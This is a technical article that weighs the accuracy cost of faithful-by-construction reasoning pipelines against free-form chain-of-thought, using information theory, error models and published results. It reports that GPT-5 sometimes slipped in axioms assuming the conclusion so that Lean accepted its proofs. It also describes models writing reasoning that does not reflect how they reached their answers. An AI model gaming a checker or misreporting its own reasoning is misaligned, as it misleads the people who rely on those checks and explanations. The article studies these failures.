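# The Accuracy Cost of Faithful-by-Construction Reasoning Compared with Free-Form Chain-of-Thought

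## What is being compared, and how the cost is measured

Language models usually answer hard questions more accurately if they first write out some intermediate steps. Nothing ordinarily forces the answer to follow from those steps, so a person who checks them may not be checking what produced the answer. Since 2022, researchers have built pipelines in which the answer has to come from the steps. In some, the model writes a program and a computer runs it. In others, the model splits the question into parts and answers each part without seeing the whole question. Both designs give the model less freedom than ordinary prose does, which could lower accuracy. Running a program could also raise accuracy, because the computer doesn't make arithmetic mistakes.

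AQuA, a collection of multiple-choice algebra questions, includes a word problem about an invented people called Huhulians. Of all Huhulians, 30% own at least one television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. What percentage of all Huhulians have at least four? In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave this question to a language model with 175 billion parameters and asked it to think step by step. The model wrote that 24% of 30% is 7.2% and chose that option.

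The same solution fits in a three-line program:

```
owns_one = 0.30
owns_four_given_one = 0.24
answer = owns_one * owns_four_given_one
```

A Python interpreter runs these lines and returns 0.072, and a fixed rule matches that number to the option 7.2%.

The two solutions are nearly the same, but they behave differently when a step is wrong. Lanham and colleagues planted a mistake in the prose, changing 24% to 20%, and let the model continue. The model wrote that 20% of 30% is 6%, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues describe this as choosing the closest option, but 7.2% is slightly closer to 6%, so the written steps do not explain the choice even if the model was looking for the closest option. In the program, changing 0.24 to 0.20 always makes the interpreter return 0.06. No option matches, so the pipeline fails visibly.

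### Faithful, plausible, correct

A chain-of-thought is the intermediate text that a language model writes before its answer. It is free-form when nothing restricts its format or how it relates to the answer.

Stated reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the reasoning looks to people. They worried most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, such as one a judge might read alongside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

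Faithfulness is also distinct from correctness. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues describe a model that miscalculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the right value, 13, to compute the perimeter without mentioning the change. The answer is correct but the steps are unfaithful, since following them would give a different perimeter. Faithful reasoning can also produce a wrong answer. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) gives an example with the rule that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and the fact that Harry read *Walden*. When translating these sentences into logic, a model may leave out that Harry is a person and *Walden* is a book. The theorem prover then returns "uncertain", which is wrong but follows exactly from the stated formulas.

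Definitions of faithfulness vary. Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful only if its reasoning is also sound. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's narrower definition, a faithful explanation can be a bad one. The designs described below are meant to guarantee faithfulness only in this narrower sense.

Researchers have to estimate the faithfulness of free-form prose from behaviour, and the estimates depend heavily on the method. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) checked whether the reasoning acknowledged a planted hint in 10,276 cases where the hint had changed a model's answer. The share that did was 74.4%, 82.6% or 69.7%, depending on which of three automatic classifiers was used. A guarantee by construction needs no such classifier, which is part of its appeal.

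### What each design guarantees

Let *q* be the question, *s* the written steps and *y* the answer. In free-form reasoning, the model has access to both *q* and *s* when it produces *y*, and it can rely on either. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) states that perfect stepwise reasoning would require the last stage to depend on *s* alone. It adds that agreement between the steps and the answer does not establish this, because a model could reach the answer first and then write matching steps to explain it.

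A pipeline is faithful by construction if it computes *y* from *s* and nothing else. The phrase comes from the early abstract of *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023), whose system is a standard example of the first family, executed programs. The model translates the question into code or logical formulas, and a solver computes the answer from them. The solver can be a Python interpreter, a theorem prover, a constraint solver or a planner, as long as it is deterministic and never receives the original question.

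Even within this family the guarantee has edges:

- It covers the code and not the comments. Lyu and colleagues have the model write explanatory remarks between the lines of code, but only the code runs, and in their main experiments nothing forced the two to agree.
- It does not cover facts that the model supplies. To decide whether a pear would sink in water, the model states the densities of pears and water from memory and the solver compares them.
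- It stops where the solver stops. Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *Logic-LM*, pass logic problems to four kinds of solver and then turn the solver's output into an answer. For simple outputs a fixed rule does this, but for some others a language model does, and there the last step is free-form again.

The second family is factored decomposition. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, have the model break a question into subquestions and answer each in a fresh context that does not contain the original question. For example, to find out whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model answers separately when each band formed. It then receives the subanswers in a final prompt and gives the overall answer.

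That final prompt also contains the original question and its answer options. The design ensures that the original question can influence a subanswer only through the wording of the subquestion. It does not ensure that the final answer follows from the subanswers. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the model can still ignore them, so the design provides a weaker guarantee than an interpreter does.

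### What the guarantee leaves out

Both families guarantee that the answer follows from the written steps, but the guarantee doesn't cover how the model came to write those steps. The one-line program `answer = 0.072` is therefore also faithful by construction, even though it doesn't explain how the model got 0.072.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, described the general form of this problem before anyone built these pipelines on large language models. They examined two-part text classifiers, in which the first part selects some words and the second predicts a label from those words alone. The first part can determine the label from one phrase and then pass on a different phrase that leads the second part to the same label. A reader can then see all of the second part's input but not the phrase that determined the label.

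Language models that write formal proofs show something similar. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 logic problems in English and had them write proofs in Lean, a language whose checker accepts only valid proofs. In one set-up, the model first translated the premises into axioms, then had to prove the conclusion in a second stage without changing those axioms. GPT-5 sometimes added axioms anyway. In 59 of the 105 such cases that the researchers classified, it assumed the conclusion. Lean accepted these proofs because any statement follows from itself, but the added axioms can be found by comparing the two stages. DeepSeek-R1 almost never altered the axioms, but it made some errors in the first translation, which comparing the stages cannot reveal.

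Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming when the models wrote the translation and proof in one pass, and 95 of the 124 wrong answers they examined rested on faithful translations. When the models could not prove something, they mostly reported failure. Still, a valid proof does not show that the translation is faithful, so the translation needs its own check. Lyu and colleagues call the translation stage of their own system "still opaque".

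### Why a structured trace is not enough

Many systems ask the model for a checklist or a table of intermediate values and then let the model write the final answer underneath. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the result, which looks much like an executed program, also works like one.

The researchers chose four tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate structure into the answer, so each edit to the structure leads to exactly one correct answer. In one task, the structure is a marking rubric for a chemistry answer, and the grade is the number of items marked true. In another, it is a trace of a short Python function, listing the value of each variable line by line. One example function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result, so when called on 3, it sets *y* to 4 and returns 8. The researchers changed the trace to read *y* = 7, left the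 function and the input in view, and had the model write only the final value. A model that works from the trace writes 14, while one that works from the function writes 8.

For each model, Somov and colleagues counted how often the original answer agreed with the model's own structure, and how often the model both passed that test and followed the edit. The difference is the share of items on which the model looked consistent but then did not follow the edit. Across twelve open-weight models, this difference averaged around 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the four tasks and was smaller on the fourth, which involved queries over tables.

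Larger models did not reliably do better. The largest, Qwen3-235B, agreed with its own Python traces 74% of the time, but it both agreed with them and followed the edited trace only 16% of the time, probably because a model that can work out the function directly has little use for the trace. The strongest models did much better on the chemistry task, where the grade is hard to guess without counting the rubric.

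Stronger instructions made little difference. Qwen-3 8B followed edited Python traces no more often when the prompt told it to treat the structure as the ultimate truth. Training the model to prefer answers that respect the edit worked better, though unevenly across tasks. Having a tool compute the final answer from the structure, instead of the model, nearly closed the gap, which fell below 3 points in most of the combinations tested.

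Models may bypass the structure, or they may try to use it and miscount. The tool result fits both explanations, because a tool removes both problems. The difference hardly matters for the choice of design, since in either case the answer did not come from the steps until something other than the model computed it. Even with the tool, the model had to copy its structure into the tool call, and one small model, Gemma-2 2B, still showed a gap of 26 points on the chemistry task. A pipeline that sends the model's text straight to the interpreter avoids the copying. The researchers switched off the Qwen models' long reasoning and tested no closed frontier model, so the size of the gap in current reasoning models could be quite different.

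### The accuracy cost

The accuracy cost, in percentage points, is the accuracy of free-form reasoning minus the accuracy of the constrained pipeline, for the same model on the same questions. A negative cost means the pipeline is more accurate.

Programs sometimes fail to run, so the pipeline's accuracy has two sources:

pipeline accuracy = *e* × *a* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Here *e* is the execution rate, the share of questions for which the program runs and returns an answer, and *a* is the accuracy on those questions. The last term, *f*, is the accuracy of the fallback, the method the pipeline uses when the program fails, which is often ordinary chain-of-thought.

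Suppose 95% of programs run and 90% of those give the right answer. Without a fallback, the pipeline answers 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of questions correctly. If a fallback to free-form reasoning handles the remaining 5% and is right 60% of the time, it adds 3 points, for a total of 88.5%, but its answers are not faithful by construction. If free-form reasoning alone scores 88%, the accuracy cost is +2.5 points without the fallback and −0.5 with it, so the fallback changes the sign of the cost without any change in the programs.

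Real results can depend on this far more. Pan and colleagues report execution rates and the accuracy of executed programs, so the split is easy to calculate. Their system falls back on chain-of-thought when a program fails to execute. The table applies the formula to their GPT-4 results, before any retries, on FOLIO (logic problems written by experts) and AR-LSAT (analytical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test).

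| | *e* | *a* | Points from programs | Points from fallback | Free-form accuracy | Cost with fallback | Cost without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 95.0% | 90.0% | 85.5 | 3.0 | 88.0% | −0.5 | +2.5 |
| GPT-4, FOLIO | 79.9% | 80.4% | 64.2 | 14.7 | 70.6% | −8.3 | +6.3 |
| GPT-4, AR-LSAT | 32.6% | 60.0% | 19.6 | 23.5 | 35.1% | −8.0 | +15.5 |

On AR-LSAT the pipeline beats free-form reasoning by 8 points, but more than half of its correct answers come from falling back to free-form reasoning. The accuracy difference with the fallback is the relevant measure for readers who only want right answers. Readers who need every answer to carry the guarantee can use the last column, or let the pipeline decline to answer and report how often it does.

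A fair comparison with *a* would measure free-form accuracy only on the questions whose programs run, because those questions are probably easier to formalise and may be easier in general. The AR-LSAT figures, 60% for *a* and 35% for free-form accuracy, do not cover the same set of questions.

### What makes a comparison fair

The formula settles the bookkeeping. Whether the resulting number means anything depends on how the researchers treated the two sides.

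- Both sides need the same model and the same questions, and preferably the same worked examples in the prompt. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used one set of 14 example questions for every method that needed examples, although they first picked those questions to suit factored decomposition.
- Both sides need the same token budget. A pipeline that calls the model ten times per question should face a free-form baseline that may spend as much, for instance by sampling several answers and taking a majority vote.
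- The free-form baseline has to be a strong one. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the system of Lyu and colleagues led chain-of-thought by 9.0 points when each method gave a single answer, and by 2.0 when each took a majority vote over 40. For a model trained to reason at length, a strong baseline means leaving that reasoning switched on.
- Retries count. Pan and colleagues also tried feeding the solver's error messages back to the model, which raised GPT-4's execution rate on FOLIO from 79.9% to 85.8%, while the accuracy of the programs that ran slipped from 80.4% to 79.9%. Error messages repair grammar and do little for meaning. The extra attempts also use tokens, and a baseline with one attempt does not get them.

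Two reporting practices also make the cost harder to compare across papers. Some papers give relative gains, so the 9.0-point gain on GSM8K becomes 14%. Others leave failures out of the denominator. Kim and colleagues measure accuracy only among outputs that compile, after up to three attempts at each stage. By this measure, GPT-5 scores 69.9% on FOLIO in the two-stage set-up, but only 81.6% of its outputs compiled. Counting the rest as wrong lowers its accuracy to about 57%.

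Finally, a pipeline can lose accuracy merely because its output has to fit a format such as JSON. A careful comparison separates this loss, called the format tax, from any loss caused by making the answer depend on the reasoning steps.

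## What theory predicts about gains and losses

### What the steps leave out

Suppose a question asks how many 40-seat buses a school needs to take 300 pupils on a trip. If a model writes the program `answer = 300 / 40`, the pipeline answers 7.5, because the interpreter receives only the program, which does not mention buses. A model that writes the same division in prose can still use the question to round up to 8.

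The general form of this problem is the data-processing inequality: processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Let *t* be the true answer, and let *q*, *s* and *y* be the question, the written steps and the pipeline's answer, as before. If the pipeline computes *s* from *q*, and *y* from *s* alone, then

*I*(*t*; *y*) ≤ *I*(*t*; *s*) ≤ *I*(*t*; *q*)

Here *I*(*t*; *s*), the mutual information, measures in bits how much information the steps give about the true answer. Suppose a question has four equally likely options, so identifying the correct one takes two bits. If the steps rule out two options but omit the detail that separates the other two, they carry only one bit, and no solver relying on them can be right more than half the time.

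The bottleneck does not reduce accuracy if the steps keep everything in the question that bears on the true answer, or *I*(*t*; *q* | *s*) = 0. The program `math.ceil(300 / 40)` meets this condition. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) uses a very similar condition to define one part of faithfulness. It calls a chain-of-thought complete if *I*(*q*; *y* | *s*) is close to zero, meaning that knowing the question adds little information about the model's answer once the steps are known. An executed program is always complete in this sense, but no design guarantees the condition for accuracy, because that condition concerns the true answer rather than the model's.

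The inequality alone predicts little, because a program that only states the answer, such as `answer = 8`, also loses nothing. A loss arises when the model has to choose what to write down before it knows what will matter, or when what matters can't be expressed in the language or doesn't fit within a length limit. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, warn that a model trained from the start to answer from the steps alone may learn to write steps that merely reveal the answer. Their method keeps the question in place and blocks the model's attention to it only while the model writes the answer. This was more accurate than deleting the question. With blocking, the model's internal states for the steps still carry information from the question, so the bottleneck is looser than for an interpreter, which receives only text.

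A strict bottleneck need not reduce accuracy much either. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (2024) describes models trained to answer from a length-limited chain-of-thought alone. On average, they scored within about 3 to 4 points of a variant that also had access to the question.

### Room for working

The inequality also makes it puzzling that writing steps helps in free-form reasoning. A model writes its steps from the question, so the steps cannot contain anything about the answer that the question lacked. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026), a paper on diagnosing pupils' misconceptions in algebra, proves that a chain-of-thought generated from a fixed input adds exactly zero bits of information.

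*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) proposes counting only the information that a reader with limited computing power can extract. An intercepted encrypted message may reveal an opponent's plans completely in Shannon's sense, but it is useless until somebody decrypts it. Computation can therefore create usable information, and a format that leaves no room for computation can lower accuracy even if it discards no information.

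Most current language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Each layer performs many operations in parallel, but the fixed number of layers limits how many can happen in sequence. Writing a token and reading it back gives the model another pass through the layers. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out which problems a transformer can solve as the number of intermediate steps grows with the input length *n*. The first row of the table comes from their earlier work.

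| Intermediate steps | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰: problems for circuits of constant depth and polynomial size |
| About log *n* | At most L: problems solvable with logarithmic memory |
| Proportional to *n* | Includes simulating any finite-state machine |
| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly P: problems solvable in polynomial time |

These results concern what a transformer with ideal parameters could do, which may be far from what training produces. They assume that numerical precision can grow with the logarithm of the text's length. The positive results also assume an idealised attention mechanism and a slightly more general way of normalising each layer's inputs. The claim that extra steps add power depends on standard conjectures that the classes in the table differ.

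*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) applies this analysis to constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break a given grammar. If the grammar allows only final answers from a finite list, such as yes and no, the model has to answer at once, which puts it back in the first row. The paper's example is deciding whether a directed graph has a path from one node to another. Under such a grammar, no transformer of fixed depth can solve this problem for graphs of every size, unless TC⁰ equals the class NL, which most theorists believe is larger. With a quadratic number of intermediate steps, a transformer can solve it.

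Banerjee and colleagues prove that extending the grammar to accept reasoning before an answer in the original format restores the lost computational power. For any Turing machine that halts in polynomial time, some transformer constrained by such a grammar can simulate it. Their practical method, CRANE, lets the model write freely and enforces the grammar only between special delimiters. It raised accuracy by up to 10 points on their benchmarks.

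Among faithful pipelines, the result applies most directly to templates that have a slot for the answer but none for intermediate steps. The proof of lost power covers only finite sets of answers, whereas there are infinitely many Python programs, and they have room for intermediate variables and comments. The interpreter also performs sequential steps, so a program that searches a graph needs only about a dozen lines plus a copy of the graph, however long the path is.

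Factored decomposition can run into the same limit. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that any procedure that runs a transformer a fixed number of times is no more powerful than a constant-depth circuit, regardless of how the model was trained. This bound would apply to a pipeline with a few short subquestions and one-token answers, but not to one that lets the model reason at length about each subquestion.

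The bound seems to matter in practice. When He and colleagues erased the reasoning of open-weight reasoning models before the models gave a final answer, accuracy on two sets of competition maths problems fell by 52 to 82 points. They also prove that a single pass can produce the answer once the reasoning is finished. But that pass can use the question as well as the reasoning, so the theorem does not show that the reasoning alone is enough.

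### Knowledge that resists formal statement

Timetable puzzles rarely include the rule that a teacher cannot be in two rooms at once. A free-form reasoner can apply this rule when a clash comes up, but a translator has to write it as a constraint beforehand, or the solver may return a timetable that violates it. The earlier example about reading *Walden* has the same kind of omission, because it doesn't state that Harry is a person.

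Unstated constraints also lower accuracy when models reason in prose. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models do worse on problems with implicit constraints and everyday wording than on equivalent formal versions. So reliance on implicit knowledge should make reasoning in code less accurate than reasoning in prose only when a model would use a fact in prose but fail to state it in code.

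Some questions cannot be usefully written as a program. If the question is whether a remark is sarcastic, the model can only write its answer into the program as a constant, so the solver contributes nothing.

By contrast, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* that, in a simple linear model, reasoning written as code is never a worse input than reasoning written as prose. The proof assumes that both contain the same core information and that the additional variation in prose is noise. This is plausible for sorting a list but much less plausible for judging sarcasm. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail if code omits relevant information or if natural language carries a useful signal.

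### Exact execution and search

The case for a gain begins with execution. Tong and colleagues had models write programs for 40 kinds of algorithmic task, then compared running each program in Python with having the model simulate it. Simulation can be more accurate overall only if

P(program wrong) × P(simulation right | program wrong) > P(program right) × P(simulation wrong | program right)

The left side is the rate of recovery, where the program fails or gives a wrong result but the model still reaches the right answer. This happened in 1.61% of cases. The right side, where the model made a mistake while simulating a correct program, was 33.08%, so running the programs was more accurate by 31.47 points. The main comparison used models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 and did not fully cover frontier reasoning models. Those models probably make fewer simulation mistakes and recover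 more often, which would narrow the gap.

Search should widen the gap again. A puzzle with 20 yes-or-no choices and some rules about which choices go together has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible combinations. Each further choice doubles that number but adds perhaps a line or two to the description, because each object and rule needs stating only once. At 40 choices, the description is about twice as long and there are about a trillion combinations. The description grows roughly in line with the problem, while the search can grow exponentially. Solvers avoid most of this work by discarding whole groups of combinations as soon as one rule fails. They can still take exponential time in the worst case, but they run quickly and use no tokens.

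Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, make a similar argument about token budgets. A program can check ten million numbers with a loop of a few dozen tokens, while prose has to write out every check. They prove that a model with an interpreter can carry out every strategy a text-only model can, and that on large enough problems it can carry out more within the same budget. But the first part of the proof assumes the model can choose not to use the interpreter. A pipeline that forces every question through a program removes that choice, so the theorem supports optional tools more than faithful-by-construction designs.

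It is also unclear how much of the search the solver takes over. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026), models asked only to translate a problem routinely tried out and excluded values in their reasoning first, often until they had the full answer. How much they did this was not associated with accuracy on the same problem. If a model then just writes its answer into the program, any mistakes carry over, and running the program won't catch them. Translation can also get worse as problems grow, even though the description grows slowly.

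### A toy model of accumulating errors

Suppose free-form reasoning takes *n* steps, each correct with probability *p*. Translation requires *m* constraints, each correct with probability *r*, and the solver makes no mistakes. If errors are independent and any single error ruins the answer, then

free-form accuracy = *p*ⁿ

pipeline accuracy = *r*ᵐ

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states the first formula as a proposition under the same two assumptions. The table uses 50 steps and 20 constraints.

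| Accuracy per step | Accuracy per constraint | Free-form | Pipeline | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 60.5% | 81.8% | −21.3 |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 95.1% | 98.0% | −2.9 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95.1% | 81.8% | +13.3 |

When error rates are small, free-form reasoning is more accurate if its expected number of errors, *n*(1 − *p*), is smaller than the pipeline's, *m*(1 − *r*). Twenty constraints at 99% accuracy each give the pipeline 0.2 expected errors, so free-form reasoning is more accurate once its error rate per step falls below about 0.4%.

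If models improve equally at both skills, the pipeline stays ahead on the same problems, but its lead shrinks because both methods approach 100%. The lead grows again on larger problems. With 99.9% accuracy at both skills, free-form reasoning would solve 60.6% of problems with 500 steps and 50 constraints, while the pipeline would solve 95.1%.

If models improve faster at reasoning steps than at translation, free-form reasoning overtakes the pipeline, starting with problems where *n* is not much larger than *m*. Training on long free-form reasoning could make reasoning steps improve faster, but developers also train models heavily on code, which should help translation. The toy model cannot be used to predict which skill will improve faster.

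### When errors are not independent

Independence is the least realistic assumption, because a model can correct an earlier wrong step. Suppose the free-form reasoner with 99% accuracy per step repairs three quarters of its errors without introducing new ones. Its effective error rate falls to 0.25% per step and its accuracy rises from 60.5% to 88.2%, which is higher than the pipeline's 81.8%. Repairing about 60% of errors would be enough to match the pipeline.

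A simple translate-and-run pipeline has fewer chances to recover from a mistake than free-form chain-of-thought, because the interpreter's error messages do little to reveal a wrong constraint. The model could check its translation before running it, and a fair comparison would allow this.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object to applying the exponential formula to every token of a long text. They cite measurements suggesting that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, while the rest become easier to predict as the text gets longer. Accuracy would then depend mainly on *k* key tokens, and would decline much more gently if *k* grows more slowly than the text. They acknowledge that nobody has measured *k* and the error rates for key and other tokens together on one benchmark. Their objection applies less to a model that counts reasoning steps,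 since those steps may already be the key decisions.

Dependence between errors can also make results worse. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that with a constant 1% error rate per step, the chance of a flawless run falls below half at 69 steps. Real runs can do better or much worse. The paper cites an analysis of 2,518 runs by AI agents, which seldom noticed when they had gone wrong and often could not get back on track after the first slip.

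*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports error rates that seem to rise as reasoning gets longer. On puzzles that ask for a sequence of moves to turn one arrangement into another, GPT-4o solved 78% of those that needed 10 moves, 34% of those that needed 30, and under 10% of those that needed more than 50. In the paper's fitted model, the error rate starts at about 2% per step and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each further step. The chance of an error-free trace then falls to half after 22 steps, compared with about 34 if the rate stayed at 2%.

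Guo and colleagues estimated these rates from overall accuracy, not step by step, so other patterns of error could produce the same accuracy. They limit their claim to tasks that require tracking an exact state, and expect prose to remain adequate for most grade-school word problems, which need few steps. Many of the early comparisons used such problems, so this limit affects how their results should be interpreted.

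### Predictions that experiments can test

- If the gain comes from execution, a model that simulates its own program should do about as well as it does in prose. Accuracy should rise only when an interpreter runs the program.
- The pipeline's advantage should grow with the number of reasoning steps per constraint. It should be largest on puzzles that need long searches, and small or negative on short word problems and questions that rely on common sense.
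- Formats without room for working should do the most harm on problems that need many sequential steps, and letting the model reason first should undo most of it. Any loss that remains must have another cause, such as unfamiliar syntax.
- As models get better at repairing their own steps, free-form reasoning should catch up on small problems first. If the accuracy cost changed by the same amount at every problem size, that would count against the error-accumulation model.
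- If a final stage that cannot see the question loses accuracy because the steps omit something, adding the missing detail to the steps should help about as much as showing the question again.

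## The first comparisons, 2022 to 2023

In November 2022, two research groups independently published almost the same method. Each had a language model write a short Python program for every maths question, then ran the program to get the answer. Both groups mainly wanted more right answers, rather than more faithful reasoning, because the models of that time often set up a problem correctly and then got the arithmetic wrong.

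Most of the early experiments used Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code that could also answer questions in prose. Researchers put a few solved questions in the prompt for Codex to imitate. It wrote a chain-of-thought if the solutions were in prose and a program if they were in code.

### Programs for maths questions

In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) took example questions from earlier chain-of-thought work where they could and rewrote the solutions as code. Codex solved 65.6% of GSM8K with prose reasoning and 72.0% with programs, a gain of 6.4 points. Programs also did better on the other 12 tasks. On one of these, counting items of a given kind in a list, accuracy rose from 73.0% to 96.7%.

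The widest gap was on GSM-HARD, a version of GSM8K in which the researchers replaced one number in each question with a random number of up to seven digits. Prose scored 23.1% and programs scored 61.2%. In 16 of the 25 cases the researchers examined, Codex had written nearly the same prose for both versions of the question, so the main problem was arithmetic.

GSM-HARD favours programs, however. Gao and colleagues got most of the new answers by taking their own system's programs that had solved the original questions and running them with the new numbers. They checked 25 of these programs by hand and found no errors. Some of the new questions are also absurd. In one, a bumper car rink has 75 cars, of which over 9 million are red, so the number of yellow cars is negative.

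*Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) also tested models on questions about financial reports, where large numbers are common. Programs raised Codex's accuracy from 40.4% to 64.5% on FinQA, one such set of questions, and from 63.1% to 71.6% on GSM8K.

They also gave chain-of-thought a calculator that corrected the equations in its text. This raised its GSM8K score only to 65.4%. They attribute the small gain to a rigid correction procedure that missed many mistakes. But programs probably helped with more than arithmetic. On AQuA, the two methods were about equal on plain arithmetic questions, while programs did much better on equations, repeated calculations and combinatorics. A program can repeat a calculation in a loop or pass an equation to an algebra library.

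The interpreter could not correct misreadings. Chen and colleagues examined 198 wrong answers that programs gave to numerical questions from another financial dataset. The program used a wrong value from the report in 47% of them, used wrong logic in 33%, and did both in 15%.

Programs also needed a model that could write code well. Gao and colleagues compared three successive OpenAI text models on GSM8K:

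| Model | Free-form | Programs | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 26.5% | 8.6% | +17.9 |
| text-davinci-002 | 46.9% | 65.8% | −18.9 |
| text-davinci-003 | 65.3% | 69.8% | −4.5 |

The oldest model was less accurate when it reasoned in programs than in prose. The next model was much more accurate with programs, but most of that advantage disappeared with the third model, which was better at reasoning in prose.

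### Faithful Chain-of-Thought

Lyu and colleagues published a similar pipeline in January 2023, but their aim was faithfulness, and they applied it to more than maths. It works as follows:

1. The prompt contains six to ten solved examples, followed by the new question.
2. The model splits the question into subquestions, which it writes as comments. Each comment can note which earlier subquestions it depends on and which facts support it.
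3. The model writes code to answer the subquestions, usually directly under each comment.
4. A solver runs the code and returns the answer.

Suppose yesterday was 30 April 2021 and the question asks for tomorrow's date. A slightly simplified solution looks like this:

```
# 1. What date was yesterday? (independent; the question gives it)
yesterday = date(2021, 4, 30)
# 2. What is today's date? (depends on 1)
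today = yesterday + relativedelta(days=1)
# 3. What is tomorrow's date? (depends on 2)
answer = today + relativedelta(days=1)
```

Python returns 2 May 2021. Other tasks use other languages and solvers. For instructions to a kitchen robot, the model writes a goal, and a planner finds the actions. For some general-knowledge questions, the model writes facts and rules in Datalog, a logic programming language.

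The table shows the results with Codex, first with one answer per question and then with a majority vote over 40.

| Dataset | Free-form | Pipeline | Cost | Free-form, 40 votes | Pipeline, 40 votes | Cost, 40 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 63.3% | 72.3% | −9.0 | 78.0% | 80.0% | −2.0 |
| SVAMP (maths) | 77.3% | 83.4% | −6.1 | 86.8% | 88.8% | −2.0 |
| MultiArith (maths) | 96.5% | 98.8% | −2.3 | 100.0% | 99.2% | +0.8 |
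| ASDiv (maths) | 80.0% | 80.2% | −0.2 | 84.2% | 84.4% | −0.2 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 42.1% | 47.2% | −5.1 | 52.0% | 61.4% | −9.4 |
| SayCan (robot plans) | 86.4% | 89.3% | −2.9 | 89.3% | 94.2% | −4.9 |
| Date Understanding | 59.9% | 81.6% | −21.7 | 63.8% | 85.5% | −21.7 |
| Sports Understanding | 98.6% | 99.1% | −0.5 | 98.0% | 99.0% | −1.0 |
| CLUTRR (family relationships) | 48.5% | 58.9% | −10.4 | 45.7% | 71.9% | −26.2 |
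| StrategyQA (general knowledge) | 72.5% | 63.0% | +9.5 | 79.8% | 65.2% | +14.6 |

With single answers, the pipeline was ahead on nine of the ten datasets. Some of these leads mean less than they seem to:

- On Date Understanding, chain-of-thought was not the best free-form method. Least-to-most prompting, which breaks a question into simpler ones in prose, scored 76.6%. Against that baseline, the pipeline's lead falls from 21.7 points to 5.0.
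- On CLUTRR, the solver came with a set of kinship rules, for example that a daughter's son is a grandson. The free-form model had to supply these rules itself.
- SayCan has only 103 test questions, so a lead of 2.9 points is three questions.

Voting cut the pipeline's lead on GSM8K because it added 14.7 points to chain-of-thought and only 7.7 to the pipeline. A likely reason is that arithmetic slips lead to many different wrong answers, so the right one can still get the most votes. But voting increased the pipeline's lead on AQuA and CLUTRR, so it did not always favour chain-of-thought.

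### The loss on StrategyQA

StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions with unstated steps. To answer whether Aristotle used a laptop, for example, a model has to compare Aristotle's dates with the invention of the laptop without being told to. The pipeline scored 63.0%, slightly below the 63.9% that Codex scored when it answered without any reasoning.

Lyu and colleagues examined 70 questions that chain-of-thought got right and the pipeline got wrong. The largest group, 29%, had syntax errors in the Datalog code, which they attribute to Codex probably having seen little Datalog in training. In another 24%, Codex kept generating subquestions. Asked whether potatoes are native to Europe, it placed them in the Andes, the Andes in South America, and so on up to the universe, the multiverse and a long series of invented "verses". Irrelevant subquestions accounted for 17%, and wrong facts and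 wrong reasoning for 10% each.

At least in this sample, then, much of the loss came from failures to produce a working program. A better-known language or a stronger model might fix those. Lyu and colleagues also suggest a more basic reason for the poor result: many StrategyQA questions are hard because of the facts they require, and a solver does not help recall facts.

Accuracy may overstate how well the pipeline reasons here, because a bad program can easily get a yes-or-no answer right by chance. When the final answer was right, human reviewers judged the reasoning fully correct in 66.7% of StrategyQA cases, compared with 92% for maths, though the reviewers were sometimes mistaken.

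### Removing the solver

To measure what the solver contributes, Lyu and colleagues had Codex write the program and then state the answer itself, instead of having the solver run the program. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 72.3% to 21.5%. Gao and colleagues ran nearly the same test and got 23.2%. In both studies, Codex scored just under 20% when it answered with no intermediate steps, so writing a program without running it barely improved accuracy.

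Chain-of-thought scored 63.3% without an interpreter, so this result does not mean that an interpreter is worth 50 points compared with prose. Prose has an advantage over unexecuted code because it states each result, such as 2 × 3 = 6, and the model can use the 6 in its next step. A program contains only `2 * 3`, so a model that has to answer right after the last line must work out all the values at once. Later experiments more cleanly separate the effect of writing code from the effect of running it.

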